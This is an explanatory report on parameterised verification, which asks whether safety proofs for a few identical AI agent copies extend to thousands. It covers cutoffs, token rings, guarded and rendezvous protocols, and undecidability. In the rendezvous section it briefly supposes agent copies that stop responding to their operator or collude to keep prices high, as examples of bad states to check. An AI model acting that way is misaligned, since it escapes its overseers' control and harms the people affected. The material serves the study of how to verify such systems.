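# Do safety guarantees survive when thousands of identical AI agent copies interact?

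## What does it mean to guarantee safety for any number of copies?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing its own actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. A developer can run as many copies of an agent as the hardware allows, and those copies often share files, databases, markets or message boards. If the developer has tested only one agent, or ten, the results may not hold once thousands of copies interact. Computer scientists have worked on a theoretical version of this problem since the 1980s, called parameterised verification, which means proving that a property holds in systems of every size, with the number of copies as the parameter.

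AI agents already run in large numbers. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This figure indicates how large a group of interacting agents could become, not how large any is now, because an account is not a running copy and two people's agents may never touch the same resource. Agents working together on a single job are better evidence of interaction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents running one Anthropic model, with one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In September 2026, OpenAI used a larger group on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. TechSpot's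 *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked through the system cards that developers publish about their new models and found no multi-agent evaluations except some basic capability tests in one Anthropic card and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. Anderson also argues that many safety properties of single agents do not carry over to groups. Some failures of scale are mundane. Before giving each agent its own virtual machine, Martin's team tried running whole groups on one shared machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk or processor time. A developer who tested only ten copies might not have seen this problem.

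### Templates, copies and a shared lock

A template is the description a developer uses to make all the copies. It can be a program, an automaton (a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them), or a language model with its prompt. A copy is one running agent made from the template. Copies share the same program or model weights, but each may have its own memories and inputs. An instance is a fixed number n of copies together with their environment.

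*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) formalises the idea of "any number of copies" with an agent template. The template consists of a finite set of local states, one initial state, the actions available in each state, and a rule that fixes the next state after each action. Each choice of n, the number of copies, gives one concrete system, so the template defines an infinite family of systems. The global state of a system is the list of its copies' local states at one moment.

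The rest of the definitions use a small example in which several copies write to one database. To write, a copy must hold the lock, a marker that only one copy may hold at a time. The template has three local states: idle, waiting and writing. An idle copy may start waiting at any time. A waiting copy that finds the lock free takes it and starts writing in one indivisible step. A writing copy eventually finishes, releases the lock and returns to idle.

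Agents do use locks like this. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of a model work on one codebase. Each copy claimed a task by writing a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the later one to choose another.

A safety property states that something bad never happens. For the database, the property is that no two copies ever write at the same time. The template above has this property with any number of copies, because a copy must take the lock to start writing, and the lock is free only when no copy is writing.

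A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, here that every waiting copy eventually writes. One copy alone always gets its turn. With two copies the property can fail, because the first may finish, go idle, start waiting again and retake the lock before the second gets to it, and may repeat this forever. So the same template guarantees safety for any number of copies but liveness for only one. An observer can catch a safety violation, because it happens at a definite moment and leaves a finite record, but can't confirm a liveness violation just by waiting, because a copy that has waited for an hour might still get the lock a minute later.

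The "eventually" in the liveness property has no deadline, which matters in practice. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that the coarse locks in tools like Git suit one developer but are unworkable for hundreds of concurrent agents. The agents Lin describes peak at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per second. If every commit needed the same lock, each agent could hold it for only about a thousandth of a second. A fair queue would satisfy the liveness property, but the system would still be too slow to use.

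Small changes to the template can make safety depend on the number of copies. If each copy checks the lock in one step and takes it in the next, a single copy remains safe, but two copies may both find the lock free and then both write. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) describes the same fault in programs that communicate through a shared store without a lock.

That error needs only two copies, so a test with two could find it, but other errors need many more. Suppose we keep the indivisible step and add a waiting list with 100 places, plus a badly chosen fallback that makes a copy write without the lock if it finds the list full. With up to 100 copies, the system is safe because no copy ever finds the list full. It is unsafe with any larger number, because 100 copies can fill the list while the lock is still free. Another copy can then write without the lock while a waiting copy takes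 the lock and writes at the same time.

### Proof, statistical estimate and test

Here, a "guarantee" means a claim that a property holds, together with the support for it, which may be a test, a statistical estimate or a proof.

A test is one or more chosen runs that the developer checks for violations. It can reveal a fault, but if it reveals none, the developer has learned only about those runs at that number of copies. The developer still can't estimate how likely a fault is in other runs or with a different number of copies.

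A random sample of runs can be used to estimate the chance of a violation. If 300 independent runs with ten copies show no violation, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation in a run of that kind is below about 1%. This estimate applies only to ten copies under the sampled conditions. Extending it to 5,000 copies requires some account of how the chance of failure changes with the number of copies, and it can rise steeply. For example, suppose the template checks and takes the lock in separate steps, and any given pair of copies has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding each day. Ten copies form 45 pairs and collide about once in 60 years, so a trial with ten copies would almost certainly miss the fault. Five thousand copies form roughly 12.5 million pairs and collide about twelve times a day.

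A proof covers every possible run, including those too rare to sample. But it is about a mathematical model, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model's assumptions hold there. The lock template assumes that a writing copy eventually finishes. Carlini mentions that one copy accidentally killed the process its own loop was running in. If a copy did this while holding the database lock, it would never release the lock, and every other copy would wait forever, regardless of any proof about the template.

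### Model checking and the growth of the state space

Model checking is the main automatic method for producing such proofs. The user describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and writes the desired property as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then examines every state the system can reach to determine whether the formula holds. If it doesn't, the checker can usually return the sequence of steps that leads to the failure, which engineers value as much as the verdict. For a fixed number of finite-state copies, the procedure in principle covers every possible run.

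In practice, the number of states grows too fast for a model checker to handle many copies. If each copy has k local states, n copies have up to k<sup>n</sup> global states. According to Kouvaros and Lomuscio, the symbolic model checkers of 2013, which process large sets of states at once, could handle around 10<sup>15</sup> states and beyond. The three-state lock template passes 10<sup>15</sup> at 32 copies. A checker that could handle a thousand times as many states would gain only six more copies of this template.

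Because the copies are interchangeable, a checker can do much less work by recording only how many copies are in each state, not which ones. Esparza uses this representation for crowds of identical programs without identities. The table compares the two ways of describing the lock example.

| Copies | Global states, listing each copy (up to) | Global states, counting copies per local state (up to) |
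|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 21 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 32 | about 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 561 |
| 1,000 | about 10<sup>477</sup> | 501,501 |

Counting how many copies are in each state makes a thousand copies of a three-state template easy to check. It helps less with richer templates, because a thousand copies with 20 local states still allow about 10<sup>40</sup> different combinations of counts. The method also depends on the copies being interchangeable. If the rules treat copy number 7 differently from copy number 8, the checker has to track which copy is in which state.

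Checking sizes one at a time can't prove safety for every size, even with unlimited computing power, because there are infinitely many. Checking every size from 1 to 1,000 establishes the property for those sizes but doesn't imply that it holds at 1,001. In the example of the waiting list with 100 places, a developer could check every size up to 100 and find each one safe, even though every larger size is unsafe.

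Guaranteeing safety for any number of copies requires a single argument that covers systems of every size. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, defines the parameterised model checking problem as deciding, given the templates, a way of arranging the copies and a property, whether the instance of size n has the property for every natural number n. The property must make sense at every size, so its author writes it with variables that range over copies. For example, "For any two different copies i and j, i and j are never both writing" replaces the 499,500 separate conditions that would be needed for 1,000 named copies.

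In Esparza's simple form of the safety problem, the input is a template and one of its states, marked as unsafe. The question is whether, for some number of copies, some run brings at least one copy into the unsafe state. Our database fits this form once we add an error state that a writing copy enters if it meets another writer. The database is then safe for any number of copies exactly when no copy can ever reach the error state, however many copies there are.

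### Cutoffs and emergence thresholds

Engineers informally check a few small systems and trust that any error in a large one would already have appeared. Bloem and colleagues point out that for some classes of system, this can be turned into a theorem. A cutoff is a number c such that the results for systems of up to c copies determine the result for all larger systems. Most importantly here, if the property holds in every system with up to c copies, it holds in every larger one. Checking the property for any number of copies then takes only a finite number of ordinary model-checking runs.

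Knowing only that a cutoff exists is not very useful. In all the lock examples, a safety violation at one size is also possible at every larger size, because the additional copies can stay idle. If the smallest unsafe instance has m copies, then m is a cutoff, and if no instance is unsafe, any number is. So a cutoff always exists, but finding it this way requires already knowing whether any instance is unsafe. A useful theorem gives the number in advance, using features that can be read off the template, such as its number of local states and how the copies communicate. Computer scientists have proved such theorems for several restricted classes of template, but no algorithm can solve the problem for templates in general.

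An emergence threshold is a number of copies at and above which a property always holds, though it may fail for smaller numbers. The property may be desirable, such as the ability to produce a valid database record when each record must be confirmed by two copies other than its author. One or two copies can never produce a valid record, but any group of three or more can, so the emergence threshold is 3. Someone who asked only whether the property holds for every number of copies would learn that it doesn't, but not that it fails only in groups too small to matter.

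The property may also be a dangerous one. With the 100-place waiting list, "two copies can write at once" has an emergence threshold of 101, which is also the smallest cutoff for the safety property that forbids it. The two numbers are equal because both mark the first violation. In the original, correct lock, the violation never occurs, so it has no emergence threshold, yet every number is a cutoff for safety. An emergence threshold describes what the copies do, while a cutoff describes how much checking is enough, which one can know before running any checks.

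Seeing a behaviour in one large group does not establish an emergence threshold either, because the behaviour must occur at every size above the threshold. For example, 1,000 copies can all be working in pairs at the same moment, but 1,001 cannot, and 1,002 can again. This behaviour has no emergence threshold, no matter how many even-sized groups show it.

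## When does checking a few copies settle the case for every number?

For several kinds of template, computer scientists have proved that checking a handful of copies is enough. Most of these proofs show how to turn any run of a large instance into a run of a small instance that matches it in everything the property mentions. If the large run contains a violation, the small run does too, so if a model checker finds no violation in the small instance, the large one has none either. Bloem and colleagues describe the general method as relating an instance with exactly c copies to one with arbitrarily many, which suffices to prove that c is a cutoff.

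### How a small ring imitates a large one

Suppose 1,000 copies are arranged in a ring. Exactly one copy at a time holds a marker called the token, which it later passes to the next copy. A copy should write to the database only while it holds the token. This rule concerns one copy at a time, so to check whether any copy ever breaks it, we can follow a single copy and treat the other 999 as its surroundings.

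The small instance is a ring of two, made up of the copy we follow and one stand-in for the other 999. Whenever the followed copy takes a step in the large ring, it takes the same step in the small one. The stand-in holds the token while the token travels among the other copies in the large ring, and passes it on when the followed copy receives it there. The followed copy goes through the same states in the same order in both rings, so if it ever writes without the token in the large ring, it also does so in the small one. The argument also works in reverse, so any violation in the ring of two can also happen in the ring of 1,000.

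The two runs differ in length, since the token makes 1,000 hops to get round the large ring and two to get round the small one. Lipparini (2019), in *Decision Techniques for Parameterized Verification*, works through the ring proofs in full and handles this difference with stuttering equivalence. Two runs match if one can cut them into the same number of segments so that every state in a segment of one run agrees with every state in the corresponding segment of the other. Corresponding segments may have different lengths, so 999 hops out of view can match a single such hop.

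The property may not use the operator "at the next step" because that operator can be used to count copies. The operators in these theorems' formulas, "always", "eventually" and "until", describe the order of events but not how many steps lie between them. In a ring whose copies only pass the token on, the token returns to a copy after exactly as many steps as there are copies. The property "the token returns within 100 steps" therefore holds in every ring of up to 100 copies and fails in every larger one. The same formula can be written with any other number, so no single cutoff could work for all such formulas.

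Because the theorems leave out this operator, they can establish that every copy in the ring eventually gets the token, but not that it does so by any given deadline.

### Rings that pass a token

Emerson and Namjoshi published the ring theorems in 1995. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) spell out the conditions in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*. At each step, one copy either makes an internal move or hands the token to a neighbour. The token carries no data, and a copy can't choose which neighbour to send it to or accept it from. In every endless run of the template, sending and receiving alternate, so a copy can't keep the token forever or refuse it forever.

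Under these conditions, the cutoff depends only on which copies the property refers to. The small ring must contain those copies, plus one more copy to represent each gap between them.

| Copies the property mentions | Largest number of gaps | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one copy | 1 | 2 |
| A copy and the next one in the ring | 1 | 3 |
| Any two different copies | 2 | 4 |
| A copy, the next one, and any third copy | 2 | 5 |

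A ring of three copies is too small for checking properties that involve two different copies. In a ring of three, any two copies are neighbours, so one always hands the token directly to the other. In a ring of four, this fails for copies on opposite sides. Larger rings add no new cases, because two copies are either apart or next to each other in one of two orders.

The cutoff does not depend on the number of states in the template, because the copies that the property mentions run the whole template in the small ring too. The proof simplifies only how the token moves among the other copies. Aminof and colleagues point out that the cutoffs hold even for templates with infinitely many states, though an ordinary model checker may then be unable to finish checking the small ring. The ban on data is essential, because there is no general cutoff once tokens carry data. If each copy could add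 one to a number written on the token, for example, a copy could learn the size of the ring and change its behaviour when there are 1,000 copies.

Lipparini uses Milner's scheduler as an example, a classic protocol in which copies in a ring take turns starting tasks. A copy needs the token to start its task, then passes the token on while it works. It may start again only when it has the token back and has completed its previous task. One property to check is that no copy starts a new task before completing its last one. Because this property concerns a single copy, checking it with two copies proves it for any number.

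Aminof and colleagues extend these results to properties that mention any number k of copies. The cutoff is 2k for rings, since k copies have at most k gaps between them. It is k + 1 if every copy can hand the token to every other, because one extra copy can then represent all the copies that the property doesn't mention. If the database agents handed their lock directly to one another in any order, checking three copies would therefore settle whether two of them can ever write at the same time.

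The 2k result for rings covers only properties about all copies. It fails for some properties that combine "for all" with "there exist", such as "there are two copies such that every copy is one of them or next to one of them". This property mentions three copies, so 2k would be 6. Two copies and their neighbours make up at most six copies, so the property holds in a ring of six but fails in a ring of seven.

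The explicit numbers also depend on the assumption that the token keeps visiting every copy. The theorems exclude runs in which it gets stuck, so they guarantee nothing if a copy crashes while holding the token.

### Copies that test each other's states

In another family of systems, called guarded protocols, a copy checks the states of the other copies before it moves. It can test only whether some other copy, or every other copy, is in one of certain states, so it can't tell which copy is in which state. Bloem and colleagues report two cutoffs that Emerson and Kahlon proved for these systems. Both depend on |Q|, the number of local states in the template.

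If the copies only test whether some other copy is in a given state, the cutoff is |Q| + 2, where |Q| is the number of states in the template. For a template with ten states, a developer has to check instances with up to 12 copies.

An example shows why the number of states matters. Suppose an agent has ten local states, clearance levels 1 to 10, and every copy starts at level 1. A copy may rise one level if another copy at its present level vouches for it. Since the other copy stays behind, a level that has been reached is never empty again. For one copy to reach level 10, others must occupy all nine levels below, so at least ten copies are needed. Ten are enough: nine copies rise to level 2, eight of them continue to level 3, and so on until one reaches level 10. If a copy at level 10 can delete the database, tests with up to nine copies will miss the fault, but a check with 12 will find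 it.

The imitation argument explains why any such fault that occurs with more than 12 copies also occurs with 12. If some copy reaches an unsafe state in a large run, a small run can reproduce this with that copy and one stand-in for each of the ten states. Each stand-in follows the route of the first copy to reach its assigned state, then stays there. Whenever a move in the large run requires another copy to be in a given state, the stand-in for that state is already in place. This takes 11 copies. The twelfth is needed for liveness properties, which concern endless runs. In such a run, the copy we follow may stop moving while another goes on forever, so the small run also needs a copy that goes on forever.

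If the copies only test whether all others are in given states, the cutoff is 2|Q| + 1, which is 21 for ten states. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a shared file with readers and writers, where a writer may lock the file only if no other copy has locked it. This cutoff applies only if a copy can stay in its initial state indefinitely and never prevents another from moving while it is there. Extra copies can then wait in that state without affecting the others, so whatever a few copies can do remains possible in a larger group.

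With tests of this kind, removing copies from a run never blocks a move, since fewer copies have to pass the test. For a plain safety property, such as "no two copies ever write at once", it is therefore enough to keep the two copies that break it. Runs that come to a standstill need more copies, because removing a copy may free the ones it was blocking. To preserve the standstill, we keep up to two copies in each occupied state. One per state is not enough, because two copies that each wait until nobody else is waiting will block each other forever, but either of them alone would go ahead. Two copies for each of ten states, plus the one the property is about, make 21.

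The lock template from the previous section fits these conditions if we read "the lock is free" as "no other copy is writing". An idle copy may stay idle, and it never stops another copy from writing. The template has three states, so its cutoff is seven copies.

Checks of this size are feasible. Twelve copies with ten states each have up to 10<sup>12</sup> global states if the checker tracks each copy's state separately, but only 293,930 if it counts the copies in each state. For 21 copies, counting gives about 14.3 million. Later papers, including *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* (2015) and *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017), look for smaller cutoffs. Neither theorem covers templates that mix the two kinds of test, and no general method exists for them.

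The theorems assume that a copy tests all the others and moves in one indivisible step. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík note in *All for the Price of Few* that real programs usually check the other copies one after another in a loop, while those copies may be changing state. A model with indivisible tests therefore leaves out some of what the real system can do, including the fault in which two copies both find the lock free.

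### Copies that meet in pairs

In rendezvous communication, exactly two copies meet and both change state. In *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, Horn and Sangnier (2020) study whether copies that all start in the same initial state can all end up in a given final state at the same time. They ask whether there is a group size at and above which this is always possible. They call that size a cut-off, but in this report's terms it is an emergence threshold, because smaller groups may not be able to do it.

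The final state may be a bad outcome, in which a copy has stopped responding to its operator, for example, or has joined an agreement to keep prices high. The question is then whether every sufficiently large group can end up with all its members in that state. Here "can" means that some sequence of meetings leads there, however unlikely.

Having many copies doesn't guarantee that they can all become "agreed". If the only rule is that two idle copies become agreed when they meet, any even number of copies can all become agreed, but an odd number always leaves one idle.

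Horn and Sangnier prove that in systems without a leader, if n copies can all reach the final state and n + 1 copies can too, then so can any number of copies from n<sup>2</sup> upwards.

The proof splits a large group into smaller ones. Suppose there are m copies, where m is at least n<sup>2</sup>. Dividing m by n gives m = A·n + R, where the remainder R is less than n. Because m is at least n<sup>2</sup>, A is at least n, which is greater than R. We can therefore form R groups of n + 1 copies and A − R groups of n copies. Together they contain R(n + 1) + (A − R)n = A·n + R = m copies. The first group goes through its sequence of meetings while the other copies stay in the initial state. Then the second group does the same, and so on, until all m copies are in the final state.

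For n = 3, we know that three copies can all reach the bad state and that four can too. Nine copies split into 3 + 3 + 3, ten into 3 + 3 + 4 and eleven into 3 + 4 + 4, and adding groups of three gives every larger number. Six, seven and eight also work, as 3 + 3, 3 + 4 and 4 + 4, so five is the only number above four that this method leaves open. The method saves a lot of checking for larger groups. If 50 copies can all reach a bad state and 51 can too, then so can any number from 2,500 up, including 5,000.

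The argument holds only for systems without a leader, meaning a single participant that follows its own rules. A leader that has guided the first group to its final state may be unable to start again with the second.

For symmetric protocols, Horn and Sangnier have a simpler criterion that works even with a leader. A protocol is symmetric if either side of a meeting can play either role. Suppose every state of the copies lies on some path from the initial state to the final one. If one even number of copies and one odd number can all reach the final state, then so can every number above the larger of the two, because the additional copies can move in pairs, meeting each other at each step. For example, if 7 copies can do it and 10 can, so can any number above 10.

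Using either result still requires finding suitable numbers or showing that there are none. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) prove in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols is Easy* that an algorithm can decide whether a threshold exists for a leaderless protocol in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the protocol's description. Horn and Sangnier had proved only that exponential memory is enough for this case.

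The algorithm replaces the question about meetings with an equation. Each unknown is how often one kind of meeting happens, and the equation requires that the meetings together move one copy from the initial state to the final one. The algorithm looks for two solutions. The first may contain fractions but no negative numbers. Multiplying it by a common denominator gives whole numbers of meetings that move n copies, for some n. The second must contain only whole numbers, which may be negative, and use only kinds of meeting that occur in the first. Adding it to a large enough whole-number multiple of the first gives meetings that move one more copy than the multiple does alone. This yields two consecutive numbers of copies, as the lemma requires. In protocols whose moves contain no cycles, the meetings can always take place in some workable order, and the test is exact. Balasubramanian and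 colleagues need further lemmas for protocols with cycles.

In the pairing example, each meeting moves two copies, so moving one copy would take half a meeting. There is a fractional solution but no whole-number solution, so by this test the protocol has no threshold. If we add a rule that an idle copy becomes agreed when it meets an agreed one, the leftover copy can also agree, and any group of two or more copies can reach full agreement.

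Someone worried about a bad outcome may not care whether one copy escapes it. Balasubramanian and colleagues also consider whether all but a fixed number of copies can reach the final state, whatever the size of the group. They show that this too is decidable in polynomial time for leaderless protocols. In the original pairing example the answer is yes, because at most one copy is left out.

Even when a threshold exists, it may be far larger than any number of copies one could test, including for a protocol with a short description. The best general bound that Balasubramanian and colleagues prove is exponential in a power of the protocol's size.

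### Finding a cutoff for one particular system

The theorems above give one cutoff for a whole class of templates, but a particular template may need a much smaller one. Abdulla and colleagues remark that cutoffs that grow with the number of local states would make most of their examples intractable. Their method looks for a cutoff for the given system while checking it.

The method works with small groups of copies, called views. For each k, starting at 1, it searches all reachable states of instances with k copies for a violation. It also collects the combinations of states that any k copies might be in together within an instance of any size. If this collection rules out a violation, the property holds for every number of copies, and k is the cutoff.

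For the lock template with k = 2, the collection starts with the pair idle–idle. The method builds every group of up to three copies whose pairs are all in the collection, lets each group take one step, and adds any new pairs that result. Idle–waiting, waiting–waiting, idle–writing and waiting–writing soon appear, but writing–writing never appears, because a copy can start writing only if no other copy is writing. The collection is complete when a round adds no new pair. Since it doesn't contain writing–writing, no two copies ever write at once in an instance of any size. With k = 1, the method would have been inconclusive, because it would establish only that a single copy can be idle, waiting or writing, which doesn't rule out two copies writing at once.

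Groups of three are large enough because a move of this kind depends on at most one copy outside the pair. Abdulla and colleagues prove that groups of k + 1 are enough for several kinds of communication, including both kinds of test in guarded protocols. Meetings of more than two copies need somewhat larger groups.

The main example is Burns' protocol, which gives copies in a row exclusive access to a shared resource. Each copy has six local states. With k = 2, the method collects all ordered pairs of states except two, and one of the missing pairs has both copies using the resource. The prototype took 0.01 seconds. It also stopped at k = 2 for exclusive-access protocols by Dijkstra and Szymanski. A full version of German's protocol, which keeps copies of data in different processor caches consistent, required k = 6 and took 15.3 seconds.

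The method doesn't always finish. If the system is unsafe, searching small instances eventually finds a violation, given enough time and memory. If it is safe, the collection may keep admitting violations that never actually happen, however large k becomes. Some failures are unavoidable because no algorithm can decide safety for every system the method accepts. But Abdulla and colleagues prove that the method always finishes for a large class of systems in which adding copies never disables a move, such as those whose copies meet in pairs. Systems in which a copy tests whether all the others are in given states fall outside this class, since an extra copy can make the test fail. The method succeeded on Burns' protocol, which uses such tests, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

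An earlier method by Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl searches backwards from the unsafe states. According to Abdulla and colleagues, it always reaches an answer but applies essentially only to Petri nets, models in which each step moves a fixed number of copies between states. It therefore doesn't cover copies arranged in a row or a tree.

A method that is guaranteed to finish may still be of little use if the cutoff is large. The prototype built by Abdulla and colleagues failed on Kanban, a Petri net benchmark, because it would have needed k to be at least 20 and there were too many states to explore. The database with a 100-place waiting list would be harder still, because the method would have to try every value of k up to 101 before it could report a violation.

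## Which kinds of communication make a small check impossible or useless?

Every theorem so far restricts how the copies communicate, for example to a token that carries no data or to meetings between two copies. Some restriction is unavoidable. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite-state systems, whether a property holds in all its members, even though a model checker can check each member separately. Their proof lets the program change with the system's size n, but Suzuki proved in 1988 that the problem remains undecidable for identical copies arranged in a ring.

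### A row of copies that works as a computer

Esparza gives a short version of the argument using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a control unit with finitely many states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one cell left or right, and may change its control state. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

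In Esparza's construction, each copy represents one cell of the tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the head is on the cell and, if so, the machine's control state. The template is small. For a machine with two symbols and five control states, the template needs 12 local states, because each symbol can be paired with "no head here" or with one of the five control states.

The copy that has the head looks up the machine's rule for its symbol and control state. It changes its symbol and sends the new control state to its left or right neighbour, which then has the head. The other copies wait. The row of copies therefore reproduces each step of the machine.

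We mark the halting state as the unsafe state. If the machine halts, it has used only a finite number of cells, say N, so some copy in a row of N copies reaches the unsafe state. If the machine never halts, no copy reaches that state in a row of any length, because each row either runs out of cells or computes forever. An algorithm that could decide whether the template is unsafe for some number of copies would therefore solve the halting problem.

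A longer row can do everything a shorter one can, so each of these templates has a cutoff. But no program can compute a cutoff from the template, because checking all rows up to that length would then solve the halting problem again.

The argument requires each copy to have a fixed neighbour to send to. Esparza points out that such a row usually sets neighbours by giving each copy an identity, a number i from 1 to N, and instructions such as "if i is less than N, send to copy i + 1". Strictly speaking, the copies then no longer run the same code, and they also know how many copies there are.

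A small check can be impossible even in a ring, where copies have no numbers, only a next neighbour. The ring theorems gave cutoffs of two to five as long as the token carried no data, but Suzuki's ring had a single token that carried a value, and that was enough to make the problem undecidable. Bloem and colleagues describe a later proof by Emerson and Namjoshi that uses a two-counter machine. This is a program with two whole-number counters that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero, which is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can.

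A ring can do this if the copy that starts with the token runs the program and every other copy stores one bit for each counter. The value of a counter is the number of copies whose bit for it is set. To add one, the controlling copy writes the command on the token, and the first copy with an unset bit for that counter sets it and marks the token "done". To test for zero, the controlling copy writes the test on the token and sends it round the ring, and any copy with a set bit for that counter writes "not zero" on it. If the token comes back without "not zero", the counter is zero. A ring of n + 1 copies can store values up to n, which is enough for n steps of the program.

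The test for zero matters most here, because it lets one copy be certain that no other copy is in a given state. Many systems of copies can count up and down, but this ring can also test for zero. Guarded protocols whose templates mix the two kinds of test can do this too, which is why no general method exists for them.

### Copies without identities

The tape argument no longer works when the copies have no identities and no fixed neighbours. For such anonymous crowds, how hard it is to decide whether some copy can ever reach the unsafe state depends on how the copies communicate. Esparza compares the common mechanisms on two points.

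One difference between kinds of communication is who has to react when a copy sends a message. Under broadcast, all other copies react at once. In a rendezvous, a copy can send only if another copy receives at the same moment. With a shared store, such as a variable that all copies can read and write, no copy has to react, because another copy may overwrite the message before any copy reads it. A lock prevents this overwriting. While a copy holds the lock, it can check that the store is free before it writes, so each message stays until another copy has read it.

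Whether the crowd can produce a leader also matters. All copies start in the same state, and the template has to let one of them enter a special state while ensuring that no second copy is ever in that state at the same time. Under broadcast, this takes one message. The sender moves to the leader state, and every copy that receives the message moves to a follower state. With a lock, the first copy to take it writes "we have a leader" into the store. Plain rendezvous and a store without locks cannot produce a leader, because other copies can repeat any move right after one copy makes it.

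| How the copies communicate | Who must react | Leader | Difficulty of deciding whether some copy can reach the unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | All other copies | The crowd can produce one | Decidable, but Ackermann-hard |
| Shared store with locks | At least one copy | The crowd can produce one | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Rendezvous, with a leader | One copy | Present from the start | EXPSPACE-complete |
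| Rendezvous, no leader | One copy | None | Polynomial time |
| Shared store without locks, with a leader | Nobody | Present from the start | NP-complete |
| Shared store without locks, no leader | Nobody | None | Polynomial time |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if it has the right evidence, but every known algorithm may need exponential time to find that evidence. For an EXPSPACE-complete problem, any correct algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the template in the worst case. For an Ackermann-hard problem, the worst-case running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, and these functions include 2<sup>n</sup> and even a tower of n exponentials.

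A leader makes such a difference because it allows exact counting. Esparza explains that with rendezvous, one can design the template so that a copy passes a value to exactly three others, and the crowd can then store the number n by keeping exactly n copies in one state. In a store without locks, a writer can't control how many copies read a value, so the crowd can't do this kind of arithmetic. The effect of a leader under rendezvous has been known since 1992, when German and Sistla's *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* gave an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time with a single control process and polynomial time if all processes are identical.

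Esparza also treats the table as a measure of what a large crowd can compute. If deciding safety is hard for some class of problems, then for any problem in that class one can build a template that lets a large enough crowd solve it. A mechanism that gives a system's designer more power therefore also makes the system harder to verify.

All these results concern the template of a given size that is hardest to check, and ordinary software can be much easier to check. Esparza cites several groups that have verified many multithreaded programs with algorithms for the EXPSPACE-complete case.

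### Why a cutoff always exists and may still be useless

In the lock examples, a cutoff always exists because extra copies can stay idle, and the same is true of every system in the table. Broadcast is the least obvious case because an extra copy must react to each message. But its reaction changes only its own state, so the other copies can still reach the unsafe state.

The practical difficulty is that the smallest unsafe number of copies, m, can be too large to compute or to test.

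For rendezvous with a leader, the cutoff is always at most doubly exponential in the size of the template. Esparza reports a theorem by Rackoff that if some copy can reach the unsafe state, it can do so in at most doubly exponentially many meetings. Each meeting involves two copies, so a run of L meetings uses at most 2L copies, and we can remove the rest. This bound is little help in testing, since Lipton showed that a template of size about n<sup>2</sup> can count up to 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, a number with 309 digits when n = 10.

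Under broadcast, one can find m by searching backwards from the unsafe state. Take a template in which an idle copy may broadcast that it is the coordinator, which turns all other idle copies into helpers. When the coordinator meets a helper, the helper approves its request, and each helper can approve only once. On the second approval the coordinator deletes the database, which is the unsafe state. The search then finds these groups, each of which stands for itself and all larger groups that contain it:

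1. one copy that is deleting the database;
2. one step earlier, a coordinator with one approval and an unused helper;
3. before that, a coordinator with no approvals and two unused helpers;
4. before that, three idle copies, one of which makes the announcement.

The search also finds mixed groups, such as two idle copies and a helper, but the system can't start from those because all copies start idle. The cutoff therefore comes from the last group on the list, and it is three, the smallest number of copies that can delete the database.

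This kind of search always ends. Dickson's lemma, a theorem about lists of whole numbers, implies that in any endless sequence of groups, some later group contains an earlier one. The search therefore eventually finds no group that it doesn't already cover. *On the Verification of Broadcast Protocols* (Esparza, Finkel and Mayr, 1999) uses this fact to prove that the safety problem for broadcast is decidable. It also shows that an earlier procedure might run forever.

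The lemma gives no limit on how long the search takes. *The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (Schmitz and Schnoebelen, 2014) illustrates how long it can get with a protocol that has only five states and lets copies create new copies. Removing one copy from state q allows the number of copies in state c to double. Moving one copy out of state r turns all the copies in c into copies in q, each of which allows another doubling. Starting with one copy in c, one in q and four in r, the protocol can end up with 65,536 copies in q. With five copies in r, the number becomes 2<sup>65,536</sup>, which has 19,729 digits. The protocol always stops eventually, but an algorithm that confirms this by following every run has to follow these runs too.

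Even this growth is slow compared with the worst case. Schmitz and Schnoebelen describe matching upper and lower bounds for the safety problem under broadcast, at the level of the Ackermann function. The lower bound also means that no primitive recursive formula can give a sufficient number of copies to check for each template. If one did, checking every instance up to that number would solve the safety problem in primitive recursive time, which the lower bound rules out.

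A fast algorithm doesn't imply a small cutoff either. The polynomial-time method for rendezvous without a leader computes which states any number of copies can fill, without running any instance, so it is fast even if the smallest unsafe instance is very large.

### Liveness is harder than safety

When copies communicate by broadcast, an algorithm can decide safety but not liveness. Esparza and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can decide whether a broadcast protocol can run forever with some number of copies. The question is decidable for one fixed starting group, as Schmitz and Schnoebelen explain, so the difficulty comes from asking about every number of copies.

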